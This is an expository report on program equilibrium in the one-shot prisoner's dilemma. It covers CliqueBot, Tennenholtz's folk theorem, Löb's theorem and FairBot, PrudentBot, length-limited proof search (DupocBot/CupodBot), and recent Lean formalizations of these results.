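Ken Binmore objected that a rational player must be ready for opponents who reason differently. In a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, he compared players who assume their opponents reason as they do to a bridge expert who usually loses but explains that his play was "correct" and would have won if his opponents had played correctly too. Binmore thought rational behaviour should include the capacity to exploit bad play. On that view, Row should defect if Column cooperates with everybody.

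Superrationality doesn't require Row to cooperate with such a player, because Column's choice doesn't depend on reasoning that Row shares. The same is true of a player who always defects. Barasz and colleagues designed a program that reads its opponent's code, which allows it to cooperate with itself, defect against a program that always cooperates, and never cooperate with an opponent that defects against it. Binmore's objection therefore succeeds against agents that merely assume their opponent is like them, but not against agents that can check.

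### Almost the same, but defecting

An agent might also hope to share all of its partner's reasoning except the last step. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who decides that the rational policy is to cooperate unless your name is Dennis. But another player, Dana, has the same grounds for making an exception of Dana. Hofstadter made the point with two friends who have identical taste in music. One wants to go to the better of two concerts and hear the other friend's report on the worse one. The report would be worth having because their tastes match, but for the same reason the other friend will also choose the better concert.

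These replies work if both players feel the same temptation and respond to it in the same way, but they don't help Column if Row has an extra step that Column lacks. Column will still get −1, even if the two have agreed on every earlier question. Column needs evidence of similarity that would change if Row added that step.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) studies what happens when agents have such evidence. Each player submits a program, and before acting, each program receives a single number that measures, with some noise, how differently the two programs make this decision. The paper's main example adds 1 to every payoff in the table used here, which doesn't affect the players' incentives.

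Each of the simplest programs has a threshold and cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two programs' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both thresholds are 1, the gap is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2.

Suppose Row lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect a little. The gap becomes 0.1. Row's program cooperates if its noise is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time, and Column's cooperates 90% of the time. Row's expected payoff is 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9, which is lower than before. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, because Column then cooperates less often while Row cooperates as often as before. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the game between the players who submit the programs.

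More generally, suppose that the noise is spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, and that cooperating gives the other player at least twice what it costs. (Here it gives three times as much.) Two programs of this kind are in equilibrium in exactly two cases:

- Both thresholds are 0 or lower, and both programs always defect.
- Both thresholds are the same, above 0 and no higher than the maximum noise. The programs always cooperate if the threshold equals the maximum, and cooperate half the time if it is half the maximum.

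Even a causal reasoner could submit the cooperative program, because lowering the threshold now causes the other program to defect more often. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a contrived similarity measure can also support unequal outcomes. But if the measure treats both players alike, rates copies as the most similar and meets one further technical condition, the best equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma gives both players the same payoff.

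Finding the cooperative equilibrium is harder than proving that it exists. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex version of the game, with each network in turn learning to do its best against the other. In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended up defecting, because a network gains nothing by cooperating with similar partners until its partner does the same. The researchers then added an earlier stage that trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. With this stage added, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff was about −2.77, compared with −1 for full cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage, then partly unlearned this while training against each other.

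All of this depends on a trustworthy measure of how the programs make this decision. A personality test score wouldn't be enough, because a program could give the same answers as its partner and still defect. The strictest test is to cooperate only with an exact copy, but a program must be able to read the other's code to apply it.

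## What changes when programs can read each other's code?

In a *program game*, Row and Column each submit a computer program to choose their move, without knowing which program the other will submit. Each program receives the other's text as input and outputs a move, and the players get the payoffs for those two moves in the original table. A program can ignore its input and always defect, or base its move on anything in the other program's text.

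A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this new game. Write U(r, c) for Row's payoff when Row submits program r and Column submits program c. The pair (r*, c*) is a program equilibrium if U(r*, c*) is at least as high as U(r, c*) for every program r, and the same holds for Column. Every program also has to reach a decision against every other, because the game has no outcome if one of them runs forever. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) ensures this by using a simple programming language without loops.

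Tennenholtz named the concept, but the idea is older. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) credit it to Preston McAfee (1984), Howard (1988), Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and then Tennenholtz. Howard learned of McAfee's unpublished article only as his own paper was about to go to print. Howard took the idea of readable players from Binmore, who had suggested studying games between players with their Gödel numbers (which encode their programs) written on their foreheads.

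### CliqueBot

The early papers all use essentially the same program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise.

If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If Row switches to any other program, Column's CliqueBot no longer finds a match, so it defects. Row then gets 0 if its new program defects and −1 if it cooperates. Row therefore gets at most 0 by switching, instead of 2, and the same is true for Column, so the two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium.

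As with the similarity-based programs, even a causal decision theorist who expected Column to submit CliqueBot would submit it too, because submitting anything else would cause Column's program to defect.

CliqueBot also avoids the circle in which each agent waits to learn what the other will conclude, because it only compares the text of the two programs and never works out what the other will do. Howard first considered a program that would run its opponent to see how it played, but two such programs would run each other forever.

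In Tennenholtz's version, a program can easily check whether the other program's text matches its own, because one computer holds both programs as files and can compare them. Without this setup, a program would seem to need to contain a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on.

Howard's solution is to write the program in two parts. The first part gives the instructions, and the second repeats them in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the other program begins with the quoted text and then repeats it in quotation marks. The quotation contains only the instructions, so it doesn't have to contain itself. Programmers call this quining. Howard printed a working example in BASIC, with 18 lines of instructions, 18 lines that store copies of them as data, and a final END line.

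He also imagined a tournament in which five copies of this program and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. With the payoffs used here, each defector would finish with 0 points and each CliqueBot with 8, getting 2 from each of the other four CliqueBots and nothing from the defectors.

One objection is that two copies of a program are really one individual, so they aren't playing a prisoner's dilemma. Howard answered that the programs could compare only the parts they use to play this game and differ in everything else. He compared them to twins, who are still separate people. One could also write two different programs that cooperate with each other but not with their own copies.

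### Which payoffs can programs sustain?

CliqueBot is a special case of a much more general result, Tennenholtz's *folk theorem*. (The name comes from similar theorems about repeated games.) It says that a set of payoffs, one per player, is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

- **Feasible:** the players could get these payoffs on average if each chose its moves with some fixed probabilities, independently of the others.
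- **Individually rational:** each player gets at least its *threat point*, which is the best it could do if the others were trying to keep its payoff as low as possible.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's threat point is 0. The worst Column can do to Row is defect, and Row can then get 0 by defecting too.

To sustain a given set of payoffs, the players all submit the same program. It contains a plan that assigns a part to each player, along with a punishment for each player who deviates. The program looks up which player it is acting for and compares the submitted texts. If they all match, it carries out that player's part. If one player has submitted something different, the other programs hold that player to its threat point. Everyone gets at least that much under the plan, so nobody gains by deviating. The punishment comes in the same round as the deviation, whereas in a repeated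 game it has to wait for a later round.

The payoffs don't have to be equal. If Row cooperates with probability r and Column with probability c, Row can expect 3c − r and Column 3r − c. Suppose the plan is for Row always to cooperate and for Column to cooperate half the time. Row expects 0.5 and Column expects 2.5. Row gets less than Column, but switching to any other program would get it at most 0. Column's defections don't trigger the punishment, because the programs check each other's text, not their moves. The pair would still be an equilibrium if Column cooperated as little as a third of the time, which would give Row 0 and Column about 2.67.

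### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, treat programs as one kind of conditional commitment among many. Another is a shop's promise to match its competitors' prices. In one of their examples, two people are getting divorced, and each can be cooperative or aggressive, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. They can act for themselves or hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. With the payoffs used here, Row gets:

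| | Column hires a flexible lawyer | Column hires a tough lawyer | Column cooperates in person | Column is aggressive in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row hires a flexible lawyer | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Row hires a tough lawyer | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Row cooperates in person | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Row is aggressive in person | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Whatever Column does, hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good for Row as any other choice, and it is strictly better if Column hires one too.

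Kalai and colleagues require each commitment to respond to the other player's commitment rather than to the resulting action. Otherwise the commitments may contradict each other. If two shops each promise to charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices can satisfy both promises. If one player in a prisoner's dilemma promises to match the other's move and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of moves can satisfy both. CliqueBot meets the requirement because it responds only to the other program's text.

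The players can also play the original game without committing to anything, as the spouses can by acting in person, so the cooperative equilibria don't depend on forcing anyone to use a commitment device.

The theorem also covers payoffs that Tennenholtz's leaves out, because it lets players coordinate their randomness. This adds nothing in the prisoner's dilemma used here, where independent randomising can already produce every average of the four outcomes. It matters in a game that Kalai and colleagues call fight-or-relinquish. If both players fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0. If the players toss a coin to decide who fights, each gets 5 on average. If they randomise independently, they sometimes both fight or both give way, and the highest equal payoff they can reach is 3⅛ each on average.

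The players can create a shared coin toss without a trusted third party. Each player submits a proposed plan and a random number between 0 and 1. If the plans match, the commitment devices add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so that 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Row fights if the result is below a half, and otherwise Column does. As long as Column picks its number at random, Row can't change the odds through its own choice of number. If the plans don't match, the players punish each other.

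### Why mutual defection survives

Neither theorem implies that the players will cooperate. If Column submits a program that always defects, Row can't get more than 0 whatever it submits, so two such programs are also in equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that when the original game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, programs that always play that equilibrium's moves form an equilibrium of the program game.

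Mutual defection is easier to escape than in the original game, though. Row risks nothing by submitting CliqueBot instead of a program that always defects, because it gets 0 against a defector either way. But it gains only if Column submits exactly the same text. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of possible contracts. The sale goes through only if both sign the same one, which is hard to imagine without a conversation but fairly likely with one. Talk helps even though nobody enforces the players' promises. In the original game, a player who promises to cooperate still gains by breaking the promise, whereas a player who promises to submit CliqueBot, and expects the other to do the same, does best by keeping it.

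### Does this solve the prisoner's dilemma or replace it?

Players must be bound by the programs they submit. If Row could override its program after the programs had read each other, it would let its CliqueBot win Column's cooperation and then defect, for 3 points. Each program must also read the code that the other player actually runs. If Row could display CliqueBot while running a program that always defects, it would again get 3 and leave Column with −1. For Howard, a program includes any stored data it uses, so a language model's "code" would presumably include its prompt as well as its weights.

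Some real arrangements could come close to full transparency. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan, Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to give to other charities and publishes the system's source code. But Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption, since outsiders can often query an AI system but not see its weights.

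Critics can fairly say that this changes the game, because it drops two of the assumptions behind the standard result, that nobody can enforce a deal and that the players choose independently. A pair of CliqueBots works much like a contract that takes effect only if both parties sign the same text. Researchers who study program equilibrium often describe it as a different game too. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls the program game "this alternative game", and Duclaux and colleagues call it "a different strategic setting". Binmore thought of letting players read each other's programs but still rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational.

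Howard was more willing to call it a solution. He held that game theory assumes the players know each other to be rational, but has no satisfactory definition of "rational" for games in which their interests only partly conflict. He assumed instead that they know each other's algorithms. His players need no memory of earlier games, and the payoffs stay the same. In related work on language models, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) argues that the same reasoning can lead to defection against an opaque opponent and conditional cooperation against a readable one, so defection may depend as much on what the players can see as on how they think.

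The critics are right that defection still dominates in the original game, but an advocate of the logical handshake can accept this. Cooper and colleagues point out that game theorists developed ideas such as Nash equilibrium without transparent players in mind, so these ideas may be less relevant to AI agents that can read each other's code. The advocate still has to show that capable AIs would be in something like a program game when they met. Greater intelligence might help them read code, but it doesn't make them publish their own or stick to what they have published.

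### Hostile cliques

Even agents that do both would cooperate with very few others if they used CliqueBot. If Column's copy differs from Row's only in a comment, a note to human readers that doesn't affect what the program does, the texts don't match. Both programs then defect, and each player gets 0. Howard saw that a few extra spaces could divide the players into types that cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else, which he said was "scarcely unknown in the real world". Barasz and colleagues compare the result to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". If a hundred agents were split evenly among ten versions of CliqueBot, each would cooperate with nine others and defect against ninety. Each would average about 0.18 points a game, instead of the 2 it would get if they all used the same version.

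Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a program text. Oesterheld told Filan that agreeing gets much harder when people write their programs independently, perhaps at different times, and the programs do far more than play one simple game.

A program could cooperate with more partners by carrying a list of acceptable programs, but Barasz and colleagues object that someone then has to do all the relevant reasoning in advance. Nakayama, an economist at Keio University, extended Howard's idea to a "kinship-recognizing" program that cooperates with similar programs as well as exact copies.

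A looser test may also let in cheats. Howard mentions the green-beard effect from biology, in which a gene gives its carriers a conspicuous label and makes them altruistic towards anyone else who has it. A mutant with the label but without the altruism can exploit them. Nobody can exploit CliqueBot this way, because the label it looks for is the whole program. Oesterheld recalled an early programming tournament in which many entries searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thought the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

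A better test would depend only on what the other program does. A program could simulate the other program or search for a proof that the other will cooperate. The draft *loebian cooperation version 2* takes the second approach and describes a program that cooperates with any similar enough version of itself, regardless of coding style or comments.

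## How can two programs each prove that the other will cooperate?

The simplest program that bases its move on a proof is *FairBot*, named by Barasz and colleagues. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

FairBot looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can prove things about programs because logicians can encode programs as numbers. "Program X cooperates when it reads program Y" then becomes a statement of arithmetic.

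Two FairBots cooperate with each other because there is a short proof that they will. This seems circular, as any logical handshake does, since each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe putting a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% wrongly guessed that the search for a proof would fail and the programs would defect. Most thought that a proof about one program would have to contain a proof about the other, which would have to contain another proof about the first, and so on forever.

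### Löb's theorem

PA can also make statements about its own proofs, because proofs can be encoded as numbers too. Write □φ for the arithmetical statement "there is a PA proof of φ", and ⊢ φ for the claim, made from outside, that PA really does prove φ. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

if ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

In words, if PA proves "if this statement is provable, it is true", then PA proves the statement itself.

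Löb's theorem implies that PA proves □φ → φ only for statements φ that it can prove anyway, even though PA's axioms are true and so everything it proves is true. For example, if φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ means that PA never proves 0 = 1, which is to say that PA is consistent. If PA could prove that, it would also prove 0 = 1. So PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

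The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. By a technique due to Gödel, there is a sentence Ψ that PA proves equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then φ". Suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. It can then reason as follows:

1. If Ψ is provable, then "if Ψ is provable, then φ" is provable too, because the two are equivalent.
2. If Ψ is provable, then it is also provable that Ψ is provable, because PA can check the proof.
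3. From these two steps, if Ψ is provable, then φ is provable.
4. If φ is provable, it is true, by assumption. So if Ψ is provable, φ is true.
5. Step 4 is just what Ψ says, so PA has now proved Ψ.
6. Since Ψ is provable, φ follows by step 4.

Critch and colleagues compare the theorem to a self-fulfilling prophecy. They cite a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan uses Löb's theorem to argue that the cure must work.

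### Why two FairBots cooperate

Vladimir Slepnev first applied Löb's theorem to FairBot, in an unpublished draft. Suppose FairBot plays against an exact copy of itself, and let φ be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If PA proves φ, both copies find the proof and cooperate, which makes φ true. PA can prove this from FairBot's code, so ⊢ □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ, so both copies find a proof and cooperate.

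Barasz and colleagues also proved the result for two FairBots written differently. Let A be "Row's FairBot cooperates with Column's" and B be "Column's FairBot cooperates with Row's". PA proves each of these lines:

| Line | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. □A → B, and □B → A | Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does |
| 2. (□A and □B) → (A and B) | Combine the two halves of line 1 |
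| 3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | A proof of both statements gives a proof of each |
| 4. □(A and B) → (A and B) | Lines 3 and 2 |
| 5. A and B | Löb's theorem, applied to line 4 |

Only line 1 depends on the programs, and it doesn't require them to have any particular text. Row and Column can check each other without either waiting for the other to finish because each finds a proof about both of them at once.

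Both programs cooperate, even though mutual defection had looked just as consistent, because FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation and has no rule about proofs of defection.

The two programs don't need to use the same axioms, as long as both can prove everything provable in some common system that supports the argument. Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot whose axioms include the false claim that PA is inconsistent will still cooperate with one whose axioms include the true claim that PA is consistent. But the first FairBot would be easy to exploit. An opponent could be programmed to cooperate only if it finds a contradiction in PA. The FairBot would use its false axiom to prove that this opponent cooperates, then cooperate while the opponent defects, and get −1.

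FairBot can't be exploited if its axioms are true. It cooperates only after proving that its opponent will, and whatever it proves is true, so it never gets −1. A pair of FairBots is therefore a program equilibrium, like a pair of CliqueBots.

There is now an even shorter route to the same result. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) credits it to Andrew Critch, who used a lemma by James Payor in place of Löb's theorem. The idea is for each agent to cooperate if it can prove that everyone would cooperate if their cooperation were provable. Write E for "everyone cooperates". Each agent then cooperates if it proves □E → E, so PA can prove □(□E → E) → E. The rest takes a few lines:

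1. If E is true, then □E → E is true as well, since its conclusion holds.
2. So if E is provable, □E → E is provable.
3. If □E → E is provable, everyone cooperates. So □E → E.
4. PA has just proved □E → E, so everyone finds that proof and cooperates.

This works for any number of agents. According to *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, the whole argument takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

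### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. It gets 2 points, when it could have had 3 by defecting.

Barasz and colleagues think that readers who feel this is to FairBot's credit are treating the programs as people, and they offer a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and are deciding whether to go out, but you would rather not infect your friends. The virus has a "choice" too, since it could mutate and put you in hospital, where it might spread widely, though it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would infect their friends to reward it. They add that it would be different if the virus could predict what you would do and mutate accordingly.

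Their improved program, *PrudentBot*, cooperates if both of these searches succeed:

- It finds a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it.
- It finds a proof in PA+1 that its opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so it fails the DefectBot test, and PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3.

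The test needs the extra axiom because FairBot defects against DefectBot when it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that FairBot defects, PrudentBot has to prove that PA contains no such proof. PA can easily show that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. Proving that no such proof exists therefore means proving PA consistent, which PA can't do but PA+1 can. If PrudentBot ran both searches in PA, it would defect against a copy of itself.

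With the extra axiom, two PrudentBots each pass the DefectBot test, and PA can confirm this by checking the proofs in PA+1. Each program's move then depends only on whether it can prove that the other cooperates, as with two FairBots, so they cooperate. A PrudentBot and a FairBot cooperate for the same reason.

These are Row's points for each pairing:

| Row submits | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
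|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Within this small group, no program does better than PrudentBot against any opponent.

### Working out the outcomes

FairBot and PrudentBot are *modal agents*. A modal agent's move depends only on what it can prove about its opponent's moves against itself or against simpler modal agents such as DefectBot. Modal agents therefore treat two opponents alike if PA can prove that the two opponents always behave the same. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because it defects against a reworded copy of itself.

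A computer can work out what any two modal agents will do without searching for proofs. The method comes from modal logic and uses levels numbered from 0. At each level, a statement counts as provable if it is true at every lower level. There are no levels below 0, so at level 0 everything counts as provable, even 0 = 1. After some level the programs' moves stop changing, and those final moves are the ones they actually make.

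| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| FairBot against DefectBot | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| Double FairBot against DefectBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |

PA proves only what holds at every level. It therefore can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because FairBot cooperates at level 0. PA+1 assumes that PA is consistent, which is false at level 0, so PA+1 can prove statements that fail at that level.

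The last row shows a program from a reply to the online post *Is there only one FairBot?*. This "double" FairBot cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. It is unexploitable and cooperates with itself, but PrudentBot defects against it. The double FairBot still cooperates with DefectBot at level 1, which PA+1 can't rule out, so PrudentBot can't prove that this program passes the DefectBot test. Barasz and colleagues note that PrudentBot can use a stronger system for that test and so cooperate with more partners at no extra risk. PA+2, which adds the consistency of PA+1, would be enough for the double FairBot, but a triple FairBot would need PA+3.

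Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent needs something like PrudentBot's use of a third party if it is to provably cooperate with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot. Suppose a modal agent considers only how its opponent behaves towards the agent, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates in return, so the agent cannot distinguish it from CooperateBot and must cooperate with CooperateBot too.

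### Searches with a length limit

FairBot can search forever if there is no proof to find. A program that has to finish needs a limit on the length of proofs it considers. *DupocBot*, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with such a limit. It checks every proof of up to k symbols and defects if none shows that its opponent cooperates.

Barasz and colleagues expected their results to carry over to such programs. Critch had heard others say the same, but he recalls in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that he had never seen a satisfactory proof. He was a little suspicious, since things are sometimes hard to write up because they are false. It isn't obvious that the proof two DupocBots need will fit within their length limit, since the bots themselves search for proofs up to that length.

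Critch (2016) answered this question with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The theorem applies to a statement p(k) about programs with limit k. If the proof system can prove that, for all large k, p(k) is true whenever p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is provable for all large enough k, as long as f(k) grows faster than the logarithm of k. (Writing k down takes about log k digits.) When p(k) is "DupocBot with limit k cooperates with its copy", f(k) can be k itself, so two DupocBots with a large enough limit cooperate.

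DupocBot also cooperates with many programs unlike itself, roughly any program that cooperates with everyone whose cooperation is easy to verify. It defects against an opponent whose code is too complicated for it to find a proof of cooperation in time, even if that opponent would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues therefore think that a population containing DupocBots would reward programs for being easy to read.

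*CupodBot* is its mirror image and cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. It seems the nicer of the two, since it never exploits an opponent that cooperates. If it can only search proofs of up to 10 symbols, it cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion symbols, or some 200,000 pages, it defects, since such a proof would surely fit.

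But two CupodBots with large limits defect against each other. The argument is the same as for DupocBot, with the moves exchanged. If there is a short enough proof that they defect, they will find it and defect. By the limited version of Löb's theorem, there is therefore such a proof. They get 0 points each even though they cooperate by default, while two DupocBots, which defect by default, get 2 each.

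Critch and colleagues warn that two institutions that cooperate only because they don't understand each other well enough to predict betrayal may stop cooperating when they become more transparent to each other. They suggest that the institutions change their policies first, so that each cooperates once it is sure that the other will. The warning seems reasonable, although a company's culture isn't a program, and nobody can prove from axioms what it will do next.

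The programs needn't be deterministic. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. When two copies with q = 0.95 play each other, both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

None of this determines how large k has to be. Levine (2026) lists this as an open question in *Math for AI safety*, an invitation to mathematicians to work on such problems. Levine suggests starting with two specific programs and a weak proof system, and finding the smallest k at which they cooperate.

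### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. Each program's code is the other's with C and D exchanged. This doesn't prove that they make opposite moves, because both use the same proof checker, in which the letters are not exchanged. If proofs about C were a little shorter than proofs about D, the symmetry would fail.

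In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues, a group led from ETH Zürich, proved the conjecture for a proof system that they designed to be symmetric. Critch and colleagues had only listed properties that a suitable system should have. Duclaux and colleagues specified one exactly. It consists of PA plus a symbol for each action and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. If you exchange the two symbols throughout a proof, the result is another valid proof of exactly the same length. They also chose names for the programs so that exchanging the symbols in DupocBot's name gives CupodBot's name. The argument then takes four steps:

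1. Exchanging the actions in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot with the same limit, and vice versa.
2. Exchanging the actions in both players' programs reverses both moves, because each search succeeds after the exchange if and only if it succeeded before.
3. When DupocBot plays CupodBot, the exchange gives back the same two programs in each other's places. So CupodBot's move must be the reverse of DupocBot's.
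4. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets −1, whatever their shared limit. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot will cooperate, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot will defect. Both statements are true, but neither program can prove the one it is looking for. The result might be different in a proof system that treats the two actions differently.

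Duclaux and colleagues formalized all this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They designed the definitions and the statements to prove, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines in about two months. About 96,000 of those lines prove a limit on how much work it takes to check a proof inside the system. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this work grows in proportion to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues proved only that it grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16, but that is enough for two DupocBots to cooperate.

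The work also turned up a mistake by Critch and colleagues. They had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", and had set an exercise, marked as easy, to show that it cooperates with CooperateBot. But the program defects against everyone once its limit is large enough. If it finds a proof of that sentence, it defects, so the "if" part is false and the whole sentence is true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, whatever the opponent does. Experts in the subject made this mistake, which is a good reason to have a computer check the proofs.

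*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026) describes another use of AI for the same purpose, a system that turns plain-language descriptions of strategies into theorems about how they play, then proves them in Lean. For a set of nine programs, it proved 40 of the 45 outcomes without human help. So AI systems can already find proofs about programs of this kind, though the programs are tiny and were written with such proofs in mind.

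### Proving that a search failed

Duclaux and colleagues studied the 78 possible pairings of twelve programs, including each program against itself, and settled 69. The other nine depend on an open question in logic about the length of proofs.

A failed search means only that no proof of k symbols or fewer exists. Another program may need to *prove* that the search failed, and that proof can be longer than k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that searches for a proof that it will defect against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof would be wrong. So it finds none and defects. "This program defects" is therefore true but has no proof within the limit. If a search's failure could always be proved within the limit, the program's defection could be too.

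Suppose DupocBot plays a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and cooperates if it doesn't. This program cooperates with DupocBot because its search fails. But DupocBot will cooperate only if it can prove, within its own limit, that this search fails. If it can, each gets 2. Otherwise, DupocBot defects and gets 3, while its opponent gets −1.

The underlying question is how long a proof must be to show that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. The system can prove this for any particular n, in principle by checking every case. Logicians know that the proof must be at least as long as some small power of n, but they don't know whether about n symbols are enough. If DupocBot could find its proof in the example above, about n symbols would be enough. Nobody has shown that they are, so Duclaux and colleagues assume in their main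 results that such proofs don't fit within the length limit, then repeat the analysis on the opposite assumption.

This uncertainty affects PrudentBot most. Its DefectBot test requires it to prove that a search failed, which is why it needed PA+1. A program with a length limit can't solve the problem by moving to a stronger system. Duclaux and colleagues built a PrudentBot with a length limit, answering another question that Critch and colleagues had left open. It defects against CooperateBot, as intended. But if proofs of failure don't fit within the limit, it also defects against DupocBot and its own copy. DupocBot still cooperates with its own copy, so it may be the better choice in practice, even though it scores one point less against CooperateBot.

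### No program is best against every opponent

PrudentBot did best in the table of four programs, but it wouldn't do best against every possible opponent. For any program you choose, somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. The same problem arises among modal agents, because if two of them ever behave differently against other modal agents, there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 points against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets 0.

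An opponent can also wait too long before it is willing to cooperate. WaitFairBot behaves like DefectBot from level 0 to some level K. After that, it cooperates if its opponent has cooperated at every level from K onwards. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will already be defecting by level K if K is large enough, so WaitFairBot never starts to cooperate and both get 0, whereas CooperateBot would have got 2 against WaitFairBot.

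Barasz and colleagues reply that nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, and that PrudentBot is good enough against the programs one is likely to meet. That is plausible, but they admit they have no formal way to say which programs are likely.

Duclaux and colleagues tested this more empirically by simulating populations made up of eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot, in which the programs that earned the most points became more common. They used the payoffs in this report's table and, in the runs described here, let every program read its opponent's code in full. All 1,000 populations started from random mixtures and ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. When the researchers added two troll programs, one of which defects only against DupocBot, 97.5% of the populations still reached full cooperation. These results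 depend on which programs were included, but they suggest that a few trolls needn't prevent cooperation.

### From small programs to intelligent agents

The proof searches may take impossibly long. Critch and colleagues define DupocBot as trying every string of symbols in alphabetical order. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10¹³⁰ strings of length 100, far more than any computer could check. Because running the searches would be impractical, Duclaux and colleagues proved theorems to work out what their programs would do.

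Critch and colleagues point out that a cleverer search could be much faster: if both programs tried the proof of their own cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. Programs could also give each other finished proofs, which are far easier to check than to find. But someone still has to find the proof, and it has to be about the program the opponent really runs. Nobody knows how to write such a proof for a large neural network.

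An agent that can't find a proof may still have good evidence about what its opponent will do. Levine suggests logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Critch and colleagues argue that their results require only a few abilities, such as deriving beliefs from other beliefs and reasoning about how much work that takes, and that any general reasoner would benefit from these abilities. Intelligent agents could therefore plausibly reason in a similar way. But they might not be built to act on the result as DupocBot does, and two equally capable CupodBots would defect.

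Barasz and colleagues asked whether their theorems imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They answered, "In a word, no, not yet." Their main reasons were that the programs exchange source code with perfect reliability and may then need intractably long computations. They claimed to have shown only that a better approach to such decisions is possible, not that it is practical.

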